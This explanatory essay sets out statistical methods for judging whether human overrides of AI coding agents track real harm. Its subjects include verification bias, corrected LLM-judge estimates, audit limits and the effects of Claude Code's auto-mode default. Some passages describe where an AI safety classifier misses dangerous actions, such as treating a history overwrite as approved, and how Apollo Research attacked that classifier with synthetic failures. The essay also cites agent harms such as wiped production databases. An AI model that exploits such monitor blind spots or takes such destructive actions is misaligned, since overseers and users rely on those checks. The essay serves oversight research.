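Verification bias arises when people mostly check cases that a test has already flagged. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people scanned for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. Among the people with biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling the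 biopsy results up to all 500 people gives an estimate of about 117 cancers, of which the scan found about 67, or 57%.

The company would make the same mistake if, besides its overrides, it checked only the approved actions that somebody complained about. If there were 30 such actions and all were failures, engineers would appear to have caught 600 of 630 failures, or 95%, when they had caught 60%.

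Scaling up removes the bias on average, but the result can depend on one or two cases. The corrected figure would have been 87% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found 1 cancer, and 77% if they had found 2. A small audit of agent actions has the same problem. If experts audit 500 actions and find 1, 2 or 3 failures, the implied catch rate is 75%, 61% or 51%, respectively.

Anthropic's March 2026 test of its auto-mode classifier was subject to verification bias. The 52 real dangerous actions in the test came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases the 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Even a much larger sample collected the same way would leave out failures that nobody noticed.

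If the classifier tends to miss the same failures as people, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. Suppose it missed 17% of the 600 failures that the invented company's engineers caught and half of the 400 they didn't. It would then miss about 30% overall. Anthropic's analysis gives some reason to suspect this overlap. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. A user who made that request might also assume it covered the overwrite, and approve the command.

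Unnoticed failures could also distort the false alarm rate. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, or about 40. If Anthropic counted all of these as false alarms but some were unnoticed failures, the true false alarm rate is lower. Experts could easily check the blocked actions, but finding dangerous actions among the other 9,960 would require a random audit.

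### Correcting an automated judge

An AI model can read all 97,420 actions that nobody overrode, but it will mislabel some of them. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct the total. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for yes-or-no labels:

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)$$

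Both the judge and the experts label *m* randomly chosen actions. *Ŷ<sub>j</sub>* is the judge's label for action *j* and *Y<sub>j</sub>* is the experts' label, where 1 means failure and 0 means no failure. The judge alone labels the remaining actions, and *p̂* is the share of these it labels as failures.

Suppose the judge recognises 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. It then flags about 1.32% of the actions that only it has read. Among the 2,000 audited actions, it flags 26, while the experts find 8 failures. The judge therefore flags 18 too many in 2,000, or 0.9 percentage points. Subtracting this from 1.32% leaves an estimated failure rate of 0.42%, or about 410 missed failures.

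The answer is close to the truth, but the company would have done better to ignore the judge. The standard error is about 64% larger than it would be with the experts' labels alone, because the judge raises three false alarms for every real failure it finds. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels a weight *λ*:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_{\text{audit}})$$

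*Ȳ* is the failure rate the experts found, and *p̂*<sub>audit</sub> is the share of the audited actions that the judge flagged. The best weight here is about 0.24. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to its R², the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's labels explain. R² is 0.20 here, so the judge saves only about a fifth of the experts' work. Cutting its false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the saving to about 61%.

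The company can get a more precise estimate by using the judge to decide which actions the experts read. Of the 97,420 actions, the judge flags about 1,290. If experts read 335 of these and 1,665 of the others, and the company weights each group by its size, the standard error falls from about 140 missed failures to 75. The estimate still depends on the one or two failures that the experts can expect to find among the 1,665. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of AI labels for online conversations, also recommends using the model to help choose which comments people label, and basing the final estimate on the human labels. It found that correcting for the model's measured error rates did not remove the bias.

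Researchers disagree about which correction to use. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer Rogan-Gladen because it can stay unbiased even if the human-labelled examples differ from the cases the judge is scoring, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Those rates may differ when a company reuses old labels for a new model.

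*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly such reuse can go wrong. It measures a judge's quality by *J*, the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model but only 0.09 on answers from another. Errors from sharing a correction between models grow in proportion to 1/*J*, and in one comparison the corrected result favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. An agent developer should therefore have people label a fresh random sample of actions from each release. Random sampling makes the labelled actions resemble the rest of that release's actions, which removes the main objection to prediction-powered inference.

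### Why audits can't reach very rare harm

An audit that finds no severe failures can't prove there are none. If a share *p* of actions are severe failures, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly audited actions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the upper 95% confidence limit on *p*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug studies that report no serious reactions, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

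After 2,000 clean audits, the limit is 0.15%, so there could still be up to about 146 severe failures among the 97,420 actions. To show that severe failures occur in fewer than one action in 100,000, experts would have to audit 300,000 actions without finding any. At three minutes each, that is 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. If the experts recognise only half of severe failures, they would have to audit twice as many actions.

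Automated judges can search far more data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used AI graders to study about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For new kinds of misbehaviour, they set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. They report rates based on the graders' outputs, which they acknowledge may be imperfect. If misbehaviour occurred at the threshold rate, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000 would raise about three false alarms for each real case. People can check the flagged conversations, but this doesn't reveal the failures the grader missed.

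The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next action will reveal a kind of failure the developer has never seen. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of actions examined. If three kinds of failure each appeared once in the 2,000 audits, the estimate is 0.15%. The usual margins of error assume that the developer chose the sample size beforehand. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound that remains valid even if the developer checks it after every action and stops when it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, it was tighter than a simple Good-Turing bound. The new bound limits only how often new kinds of failure occur, so a rare one could still be disastrous.

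### Incident reports, complaints and claims

An audit covers only a sample of the 100,000 actions, but incident reports, complaints and insurance claims can come from any of them. If an agent wipes a customer's database, the customer will probably complain, even if no auditor sampled the command. These records are therefore better evidence about very rare harm, including harm that appears months later.

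Hospital reporting systems miss much of the harm done to patients. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals had recorded harm that an earlier investigation had found among 770 Medicare patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the 266 harmful events were absent from the hospitals' reporting systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and another 18% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record.

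Even less information leaves the hospital. Government rules required hospitals to report 15 of 94 recorded events to outside authorities, but the hospitals reported only 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. An insurer or regulator that relied on such reports would see a small, unrepresentative part of the harm.

Reports can also increase because people are looking harder. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that closer monitoring of patients on one drug can make its side effects seem more common. A company that adds a "report a problem" button along with a new release may likewise receive more incident reports even if the agent does less harm. Insurance claims depend less on such changes, because people have money at stake. But they leave out losses too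 small to claim for and harm that nobody traced to the agent.

The company can use its random audit to estimate how much harm goes unreported. If 2 of the 8 missed failures appear in its incident records, the reporting rate is about 25%, although the 95% interval runs from 3% to 65%. The company should also collect signs of harm that don't depend on anyone filing a report, such as restored backups, revoked passwords and emergency reversals of software updates.

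## Testing whether changes in overrides predict changes in harm

Once a company audits harm, it can test whether releases that lower overrides also tend to lower harm. This is like measuring trial-level association in medicine, with releases in place of trials, so the company needs comparisons from many releases.

### Collecting the comparisons

For each release, the company randomly assigns engineers to the old or new version over the same weeks, without telling them which they have. It assigns engineers rather than sessions because someone who switches between versions may carry habits from one to the other. In both groups, the company counts overrides and measures harm by the same method, such as random audits plus records of restored backups. The auditors should not know which version took an action.

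The company then expresses each effect as the logarithm of a ratio. For release *i*,

$$\alpha_i = \ln\frac{O_{\text{new},i}}{O_{\text{old},i}}, \qquad \beta_i = \ln\frac{H_{\text{new},i}}{H_{\text{old},i}}$$

where *O* is overrides per session and *H* is harm per session. On this scale, halving (−0.69) and doubling (+0.69) are changes of the same size. The last step is to fit a straight line through the pairs:

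$$\beta_i = a + b\,\alpha_i + u_i$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the part of the change in harm that the change in overrides doesn't predict.

The company should include releases that it tested and abandoned. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) analyses five trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and notes that a wider range of treatment effects could have improved its estimates. An abandoned release that raised overrides by 40% may therefore improve the test more than another release that lowered them by 5%. New models and policy changes still need separate lines because the same change in overrides may accompany different changes in harm, just as antibiotics and fever reducers can both lower a fever but only antibiotics treat a bacterial infection.

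### An example with twelve releases

Suppose a company has compared 12 releases and measured harm precisely in each. The fitted line is

$$\hat{\beta} = 0.8\,\alpha$$

and the residual standard deviation, which measures how far releases typically fall from the line, is 0.30. Ignoring uncertainty in the line itself, the 95% prediction interval for the next release is

$$0.8\,\alpha \pm 2.23 \times 0.30$$

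The multiplier 2.23 comes from the *t* distribution with 10 degrees of freedom (12 releases minus the two numbers that define the line). Converted back to percentages, the predictions are:

| Fall in overrides | Predicted change in harm | 95% prediction interval | Chance that harm rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8% | −53% to +79% | 39% |
| 25% | −21% | −59% to +55% | 23% |
| 50% | −43% | −71% to +12% | 5% |
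| 57% | −49% | −74% to −1% | 2% |
| 70% | −62% | −80% to −26% | Under 1% |

The surrogate threshold effect is a fall in overrides of about 57%, and only larger falls rule out the possibility that harm stayed the same. A company that halved its overrides could not claim on this evidence that its agent was twice as safe, because the evidence would not rule out a 12% increase in harm.

*Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) gives a formula that uses the normal distribution, with a multiplier of 1.96, which would lower the threshold to 52%. But the larger multiplier is safer because the estimate of the scatter is uncertain with only 12 releases.

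Uncertainty in the line raises the threshold further. If the 12 values of *α* had an average of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the full interval would be

$$0.8\,\alpha \pm 2.23 \times 0.30\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{12} + \frac{(\alpha + 0.2)^2}{11 \times 0.4^2}}$$

and the threshold would be about 63%. The R² would be 0.56, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.09 to 0.85. The company should publish all of these figures along with the 12 pairs, since a reader who saw only the R² could not work out what a given fall in overrides implies.

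In the simple model of overrides and harm, if only the failure rate changes, harm falls by at least as large a percentage as overrides do, so the slope should be at least 1. A slope of 0.8 could be due to chance, but some releases may also have lowered overrides in other ways, perhaps by fixing bad formatting or making reviewers less watchful. The releases to investigate first are those where harm was well above the line.

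### Noise in both measurements

Real comparisons measure harm much less precisely than this example assumes. If events are independent, the standard error of a log ratio is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}}$$

where the *n*s are the numbers of events under each version. With 1,000 overrides under each version, it is 0.045. With 8 harmful actions under each, it is 0.5, which is larger than the scatter of 0.30 in the example. If the company treated this noise as real variation between releases, the scatter would appear to be 0.58 and the threshold would rise to about 80%.

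Reducing the standard error for harm to 0.1 takes about 200 harmful actions under each version. If audits find one missed failure in every 250 actions and each audit takes three minutes, finding that many takes 5,000 hours of work per release. Few companies will pay for this, so the test is practical mainly for frequent harms that software can record, such as broken builds. A line relating overrides to broken builds may not hold for other harms, such as wiped databases.

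Noise in the override effects flattens the regression line. Deming regression corrects for this using the known standard errors of both effects, and an extension by York also handles correlated errors. The errors are often correlated because both effects are estimated from the same sessions. For example, if the group with the new version happens to get more of the risky projects, the estimated effects on overrides and harm will both be too high.

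Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show how much this matters at Netflix. They compared effects on a short-term and a long-term measure across 96 pairs of treatment and control groups. With one million users from each experiment, the slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Their correction subtracts the noise before calculating the slope:

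$$b = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\alpha, \hat\beta) - \bar\omega_{\alpha\beta}}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\alpha) - \bar\omega_{\alpha\alpha}}$$

Cov and Var are the covariance and variance of the estimated effects across experiments, and the *ω* terms are the average covariance and variance of the sampling errors within experiments. Subtracting the *ω* terms reduced the bias in the covariance by about 63%.

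At Netflix, the shared errors made the relation look too strong. With overrides, they could also make it look too weak, because an override prevents harm in the session where it happens. A company can avoid this problem by randomly splitting the engineers in each comparison into two halves, then estimating the effect on overrides from one half and the effect on harm from the other. The two estimates then come from different engineers, so their errors are independent, but each estimate uses only half the data.

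Comparing more releases usually helps more than adding sessions to each comparison. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) started with six vaccine trials, which gave mostly inconclusive results. Cutting the sampling variance in each trial to a quarter barely narrowed the interval for the trial-level correlation. Using four copies of each trial to imitate a set of 24 narrowed it substantially. An agent developer with only eight harms per version needs both more releases and more sessions per release, but once the sampling noise in each comparison is small relative to the scatter between releases, extra sessions are better used to test another release.

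Twelve releases may also contain less information than the number suggests. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, analysed 262 experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando and calculated an effective number of experiments:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^4}$$

where *d<sub>k</sub>* is how far experiment *k*'s effect on the surrogate lies from the average effect. For the typical surrogate, the 262 experiments were worth about ten, because a few with large effects dominated. If 11 of a company's 12 releases changed overrides by the same amount and the other one changed them by much more, the effective number would be 1.2. The slope would then depend almost entirely on one release.

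### Proxy metrics from online experiments

Outside medicine, companies with large websites have the most experience with this kind of test, because they run thousands of randomised experiments, known as A/B tests. They call the target outcome the "north star" and the surrogate a "proxy metric". For example, a company may care about whether people still use its service next year but judge each experiment by how much they click this week.

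Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system to look for good proxies at Google. They defined a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise variance} / \text{true variance}}}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the true effects, and the variances are those of the proxy's measured effect. A proxy can therefore score poorly because its true effect is weakly correlated with the long-term effect or because its measured effect is too noisy. The best single proxy scored 0.258, and the best weighted combination of three scored 0.302. If true effects follow bell curves centred on zero, a score of 0.302 means that the combination gets the direction of the long-term effect right about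 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That result came from tests with at least about a million users each, chosen by a company with a strong incentive to find a good proxy. It also rests on the assumption that future experiments will resemble past ones, which Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. It is even stronger for AI agents, since a new model may fail in ways that earlier models did not.

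An agent developer may want to choose among several surrogates, such as all overrides, only those that experts judged necessary, and overrides weighted by severity. Provenzano found that correcting for noise can make this choice worse. Suppose surrogate A's true covariance with the outcome is 1.0 and B's is 0.8, and shared errors add 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. The uncorrected figures are 2.0 and 1.2, and the corrected figures are 1.0 and 0.8. The correction shrinks A's lead from 0.8 to 0.2, but the uncertainty from having few experiments is as large as before, so telling A from B reliably would take 16 times as many experiments.

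In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method put 82% of pairs of surrogates in the right order, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. A Deming regression that corrected only for the surrogate's own noise did best, at 85%. These figures depend on the fact that surrogates with larger shared errors also tended to be better in this data. This may not hold for overrides, because they prevent harm, so a developer should check it with split halves first. The developer also needs the corrected slope to calculate a threshold, whichever method it uses to choose the surrogate.

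A large experiment can be more misleading than a small one if a company looks only at the surrogate. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) simulated changes that had no effect on the true outcome and counted how often a company relying only on the surrogate would have adopted them. Unless the surrogate was perfect, larger experiments led to more of these adoptions.

Chou recommends a weighted average of the effects on the proxy and the true outcome, with more weight on the true outcome in larger experiments. Chou tested this on 15 A/B tests at Netflix with 50 treatment groups, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the outcome. The best weight on plays was 48% at the typical size of five million users per group and about 90% at 25 million. Below about two million users per group, clicks got all the weight.

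Agent developers can similarly combine the prediction from overrides with a direct audit of the new release, weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance. In the 12-release example, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.30. It gets 74% of the weight if the audit's standard error is 0.5, and 10% if the standard error is 0.1.

### Near-crashes as surrogates for crashes

Unlike clicks and profits, near-crashes involve someone stepping in to prevent harm, and researchers have compared them with real crashes for years. In the 100-Car Study, cameras and sensors recorded about a year of ordinary driving in 100 cars. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) analysed the 69 crashes and 760 near-crashes on the recordings. It defines a near-crash as a situation in which somebody has to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's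 limits to avoid a crash, which makes a near-crash much like a successful override.

The study found some support for the surrogate. Among 234 drivers, each additional near-crash was associated with 1.23 times as many crashes (95% interval about 1.14 to 1.33). But the regression did not adjust for how far each person drove, and people who drive more will have more of both. The association is also only between individual drivers' near-crashes and crashes, so it can't show whether a warning system that reduced near-crashes would also reduce crashes.

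Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. The gap was wider in conflicts with the vehicle ahead, where drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes for which the reaction was known and in 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because they want to know what makes a situation dangerous and the reaction comes afterwards, but it is a serious one for a company counting overrides. If drivers became less attentive, some near-crashes would turn into crashes and the number of near-crashes would fall.

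The number of crashes per near-crash also depended on the conditions:

| Conditions | Crashes | Near-crashes | Crashes per 100 near-crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing traffic | 41 | 244 | 17 |
| Heavier but stable traffic | 7 | 191 | 4 |
| Straight, level road | 52 | 638 | 8 |
| Level curve | 13 | 99 | 13 |
| Curve on a slope | 3 | 7 | 43 |
| Dry road | 51 | 654 | 8 |
| Wet road | 13 | 98 | 13 |

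Guo and colleagues suggest that poor conditions leave less room for mistakes. The same probably applies to coding agents, since an engineer has less time to undo a bad command on a live database than in a test project. An override on a live database would then be associated with more harm than an override elsewhere.

The report also gives an R² of 0.99 between crashes and near-crashes across four kinds of road surface. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because dry roads account for most of the events and the other three points are close together. By Provenzano's formula, the effective number of points is less than two.

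An invented example in the report shows how counting near-crashes can hide a danger when the ratio of near-crashes to crashes varies. Drivers were distracted in 10 of 15 crashes but 50 of 150 moments of normal driving, so distraction quadruples the odds of a crash. If there are three near-crashes for every crash, whether or not the driver is distracted, adding 45 near-crashes leaves the odds ratio at 4 and makes it more precise. But if there are 1.5 near-crashes per crash among distracted drivers and 6 among the others, adding 45 near-crashes reduces the odds ratio to 1.43, which is no longer statistically significant.

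The estimates from real data erred in the same direction. Adding near-crashes lowered the estimated risk for every factor that Guo and colleagues tested, including drowsiness and distraction. They call such estimates conservative, which is reasonable for a researcher looking for dangers, because a factor that still looks risky is probably at least that risky. But underestimates are a problem when a company wants to show that its agent is safe, because they make a harmful release look less harmful.

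Most of the crashes were also minor. The study counted any contact at any speed, and 36 of the 69 crashes were light bumps or tyre strikes. Only 5 involved an injury or an airbag deployment. A measure's agreement with these crashes is therefore weak evidence that it predicts deaths.

### From near misses to collisions

Some researchers use extreme value theory to estimate crash risk from near misses without assuming a fixed ratio between near misses and crashes. They measure how close vehicles came to each other, for example by the time left before they would have collided, and fit a curve to the closest encounters. They then extend the curve to zero, where a collision occurs. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that this method gives the probability of a crash, which counting near misses below a threshold does not.

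Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, applied extreme value methods to the 100-Car data and found a severe mismatch between near-crashes and crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead. Part of the mismatch may arise because crashes happen mostly to drivers who never noticed the danger, while near-crashes involve drivers who noticed and braked hard. Overrides could differ from harm in the same way, because reviewers override the failures they notice and harm comes largely from those they don't. But Jonasson and Rootzén also concluded that these crashes had little relevance for improving road safety. Of the 15 crashes, 11 were too minor for a police report.

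Other evidence is more favourable. Åsljung's *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* reports that estimates from near-collisions in a 250,000 km field test were reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. Farah and Azevedo (2017) cite a study of junctions with traffic lights in which near misses and crashes had an R² of 0.70 to 0.77, but add that the ratio between the two is hard to keep stable. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) objects that the extreme value method depends on strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, which researchers can hardly check, and that many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to spare end safely.

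The method would be hard to apply to a coding agent, because a rejected command has no obvious equivalent of the time left before a collision. The most useful idea for agents is to grade near misses by severity. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (July 2026) did this by hand for 2,000 near-crashes from a later and larger driving study. It concluded that near-crashes are a practical substitute for crashes when studying events of moderate and high severity, but that their validity for extreme crashes needs more work. A company could have experts grade its overrides, fit a separate line for each grade, and measure the most severe harm directly.

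### Disengagements and accidents across companies

California made self-driving companies report both disengagements and accidents, so comparing companies might be an easier test. If disengagements are a good surrogate, companies with more disengagements per mile should also have more accidents per mile.

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first of these reports, which cover September 2014 to November 2015. Disengagements ranged from 1.1 per 1,000 miles at Google to 980 at Mercedes-Benz. The study found strong correlations, but none of them was between disengagements and accidents:

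| What the study compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Monthly accidents and monthly miles | 0.73 |
| Cumulative accidents and cumulative miles | 0.98 |
| Monthly automatic and driver-initiated disengagements, per mile | 0.73 |

Accidents increase with miles, and almost any two totals that can only grow would have a high cumulative correlation. Dixit and colleagues attribute the link between the two kinds of disengagement to trust, suggesting that drivers who have seen the system fail take over more readily. They may be right, but difficult roads could cause both kinds. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported the two kinds separately, so the correlation could also reflect a difference between the two companies.

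The other companies drove too few miles for the reports to settle the question anyway. Google drove 92% of the miles and had nine of the ten accidents, or one every 47,000 miles. The other companies drove about 36,000 miles between them, so at Google's rate they would be expected to have 0.8 accidents, and they had one. Even at three times Google's rate, one accident or none would not have been surprising.

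More miles would reduce this uncertainty, but only six companies supplied figures on disengagements, and with six data points a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. The companies also tested on different roads, with different drivers, and had different ideas of what to report. Dixit and colleagues note that the companies were generally trying to gather data rather than minimise disengagements, and had told their drivers to take over as often as they felt necessary.

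The accidents were also a poor measure of the cars' own failures, because another road user was at fault in all ten. In two of them, the driver had switched off the self-driving mode moments before the collision. Each of these two collisions counts as both an intervention and an accident, so it would add to any correlation between the two even though the intervention did not prevent the accident.

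### Published results for coding agents

A developer avoids most of these problems by comparing its own releases, with the same engineers and the same definitions. A full published test would need to report the effects on both overrides and harm for each of many releases. Anthropic's figures for its own staff include no measure of harm. The side-by-side comparison in *Wink* comes closer, but it covers only one change and reports a 4.2% fall in interventions without the matching effect on harm. On the invented line from the 12 releases, a fall of that size would leave a 46% chance that harm had risen.

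## When supervision, incentives or the agent change

A relationship that a company has found between overrides and harm across a dozen releases can stop holding without the company noticing. In the simple model, the line relating overrides to harm depends on the catch rate and the false override rate, and a new permission setting or bonus scheme can suddenly change both.

### The new permission default in Claude Code

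Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before every file write and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action instead. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it.

Override counts from before and after the switch to auto mode measure different things. Most overrides used to be engineers refusing a permission prompt, whereas in auto mode most are engineers interrupting an agent that is already running. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. A company that counts every pause as an intervention would therefore record almost 90% fewer interventions per hour, even with the same model doing the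 same work.

Supervision also changes gradually and unannounced. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each rule leaves the user fewer prompts to refuse. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so switching to it also brings some commands back under review.

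A change in how many of the agent's actions a person sees per session is the warning sign. The remedy is a fixed seeded test, in which the company presents the same dangerous commands before and after the change and records whether a person, the filter or neither stops each one. Some of the commands should stay hidden from whoever builds the filter. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic failures, it shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld a separate set. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to the withheld attacks, so the improvement probably extends to other attacks of that kind. But these attacks were more malicious than ordinary agent failures,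 so the results don't give a miss rate for everyday use.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under the two modes in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

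Users had chosen their own mode, so this difference doesn't show that the classifier cut serious harm by more than half. Auto mode was still a research preview that people had to turn on, and Anthropic did not release it generally until 10 July. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual review works just as well as the classifier.

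An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that, under either mode, serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions on production systems and 1% of other flagged sessions. If 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the flagged auto mode sessions involved production systems, the harm rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, the same as Anthropic's. Auto mode sessions also tend to run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do damage and may bias the comparison in the other direction.

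The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be more common in auto mode across all sessions, even though the percentage is lower among flagged ones.

The comparison justifies trying the classifier, but it is a poor estimate of how much harm the classifier prevents. A company about to change its own default can get a better estimate by randomly choosing which teams switch first, then auditing a random sample of sessions from both groups, whether or not they were flagged.

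### Staff judged on how often they step in

People also change how often they step in when their pay or job depends on it. One example comes from the call centre of a mid-sized American bank, where front-line staff could transfer difficult calls to an expert, much as an agent escalates a decision to a person. Employees' transfer rates for one common type of request ranged from 3.8% to 36.9%, and managers thought the variation was too large.

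In April 2018 the bank introduced a scorecard that affected bonuses and shift assignments. According to ICMI's *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard*, each call started with 80 points, could earn up to 20 more for speed, and lost 20 for any transfer. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) reports that the median transfer rate for that type of request fell from 13.6% to 8.9% in six months, and that the reduction lasted well over a year. Transfer rates above the 85th percentile did not show the same drop, although the managers had been worried about excessive transfers.

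Some of the missing transfers may have been unnecessary. To test whether people respond sensibly to such a penalty, Hathaway and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 273 participants handled simulated requests. If the first attempt at a request failed, participants could transfer it or spend more time on a second attempt that was certain to work. Some participants lost points for each transfer. The researchers varied the length of the second attempt so that they could compare groups with similar financial reasons to transfer.

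In two groups, transferring every unresolved request earned 12.5% more than never transferring. Participants transferred 65% of these requests without a penalty but 55% with one, so the penalty led some to give up money by transferring too little. In the statistical analysis of all groups, the penalty lowered transfers by 14.4 percentage points beyond what the payoffs justified. The gap was only two points when transferring paid about 24% more, which suggests that penalties most distort close decisions, as many decisions about whether to stop an agent are.

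Targets can also discourage people from overriding an algorithm. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT obtained internal documents about the company's targets, and their articles are reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. Case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Under the 2023 target, ten patients predicted to need 100 days in total could stay no more than 101. Former employees told STAT that missing the target could cost them their jobs. The company replied that it judged employees on several measures, not on the target alone, and that medical directors made the coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

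Such a target makes agreement between staff and algorithm useless as evidence of the algorithm's accuracy, because patients' stays would closely match the predictions even if the predictions were bad.

Interventions can be rare even without a formal target. Lean Blog (2026) cites a 2007 BBC report on two car factories where workers could pull a cord to signal a problem. Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. It is very unlikely that the Ford plant had only a thousandth as many problems. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) suggests that workers often stop reporting problems because nothing happened when they did so before. The evidence is weak because it comes from anonymous comments and a small set of online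 reviews. Still, an engineer might reasonably stop reporting an agent's problems if the reports never lead to a fix.

An employer can also lower the count by telling people when to intervene. Tesla has had a team of "critical intervention" test drivers who take over only to prevent a collision, according to The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*. Moving a car from an ordinary test driver to one of these drivers would reduce its interventions even if the software stayed the same.

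Suppose a manager tells the reviewers of the invented coding agent to cut their overrides by a third, from 2,580 to 1,720. If they could identify the false overrides and drop only those, the number of harmful actions that get through would stay at 400. But if they cut correct and false overrides in equal proportion, the catch rate would fall from 60% to 40% and the number getting through would rise to 600, even though the override count would be the same.

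A fall in overrides that starts with a new target or instruction rather than a new release of the agent is suspicious. The best check is a random audit of approved actions by people whose pay doesn't depend on the override count. It is also better to leave the count out of individual appraisals and assess reviewers with seeded tests.

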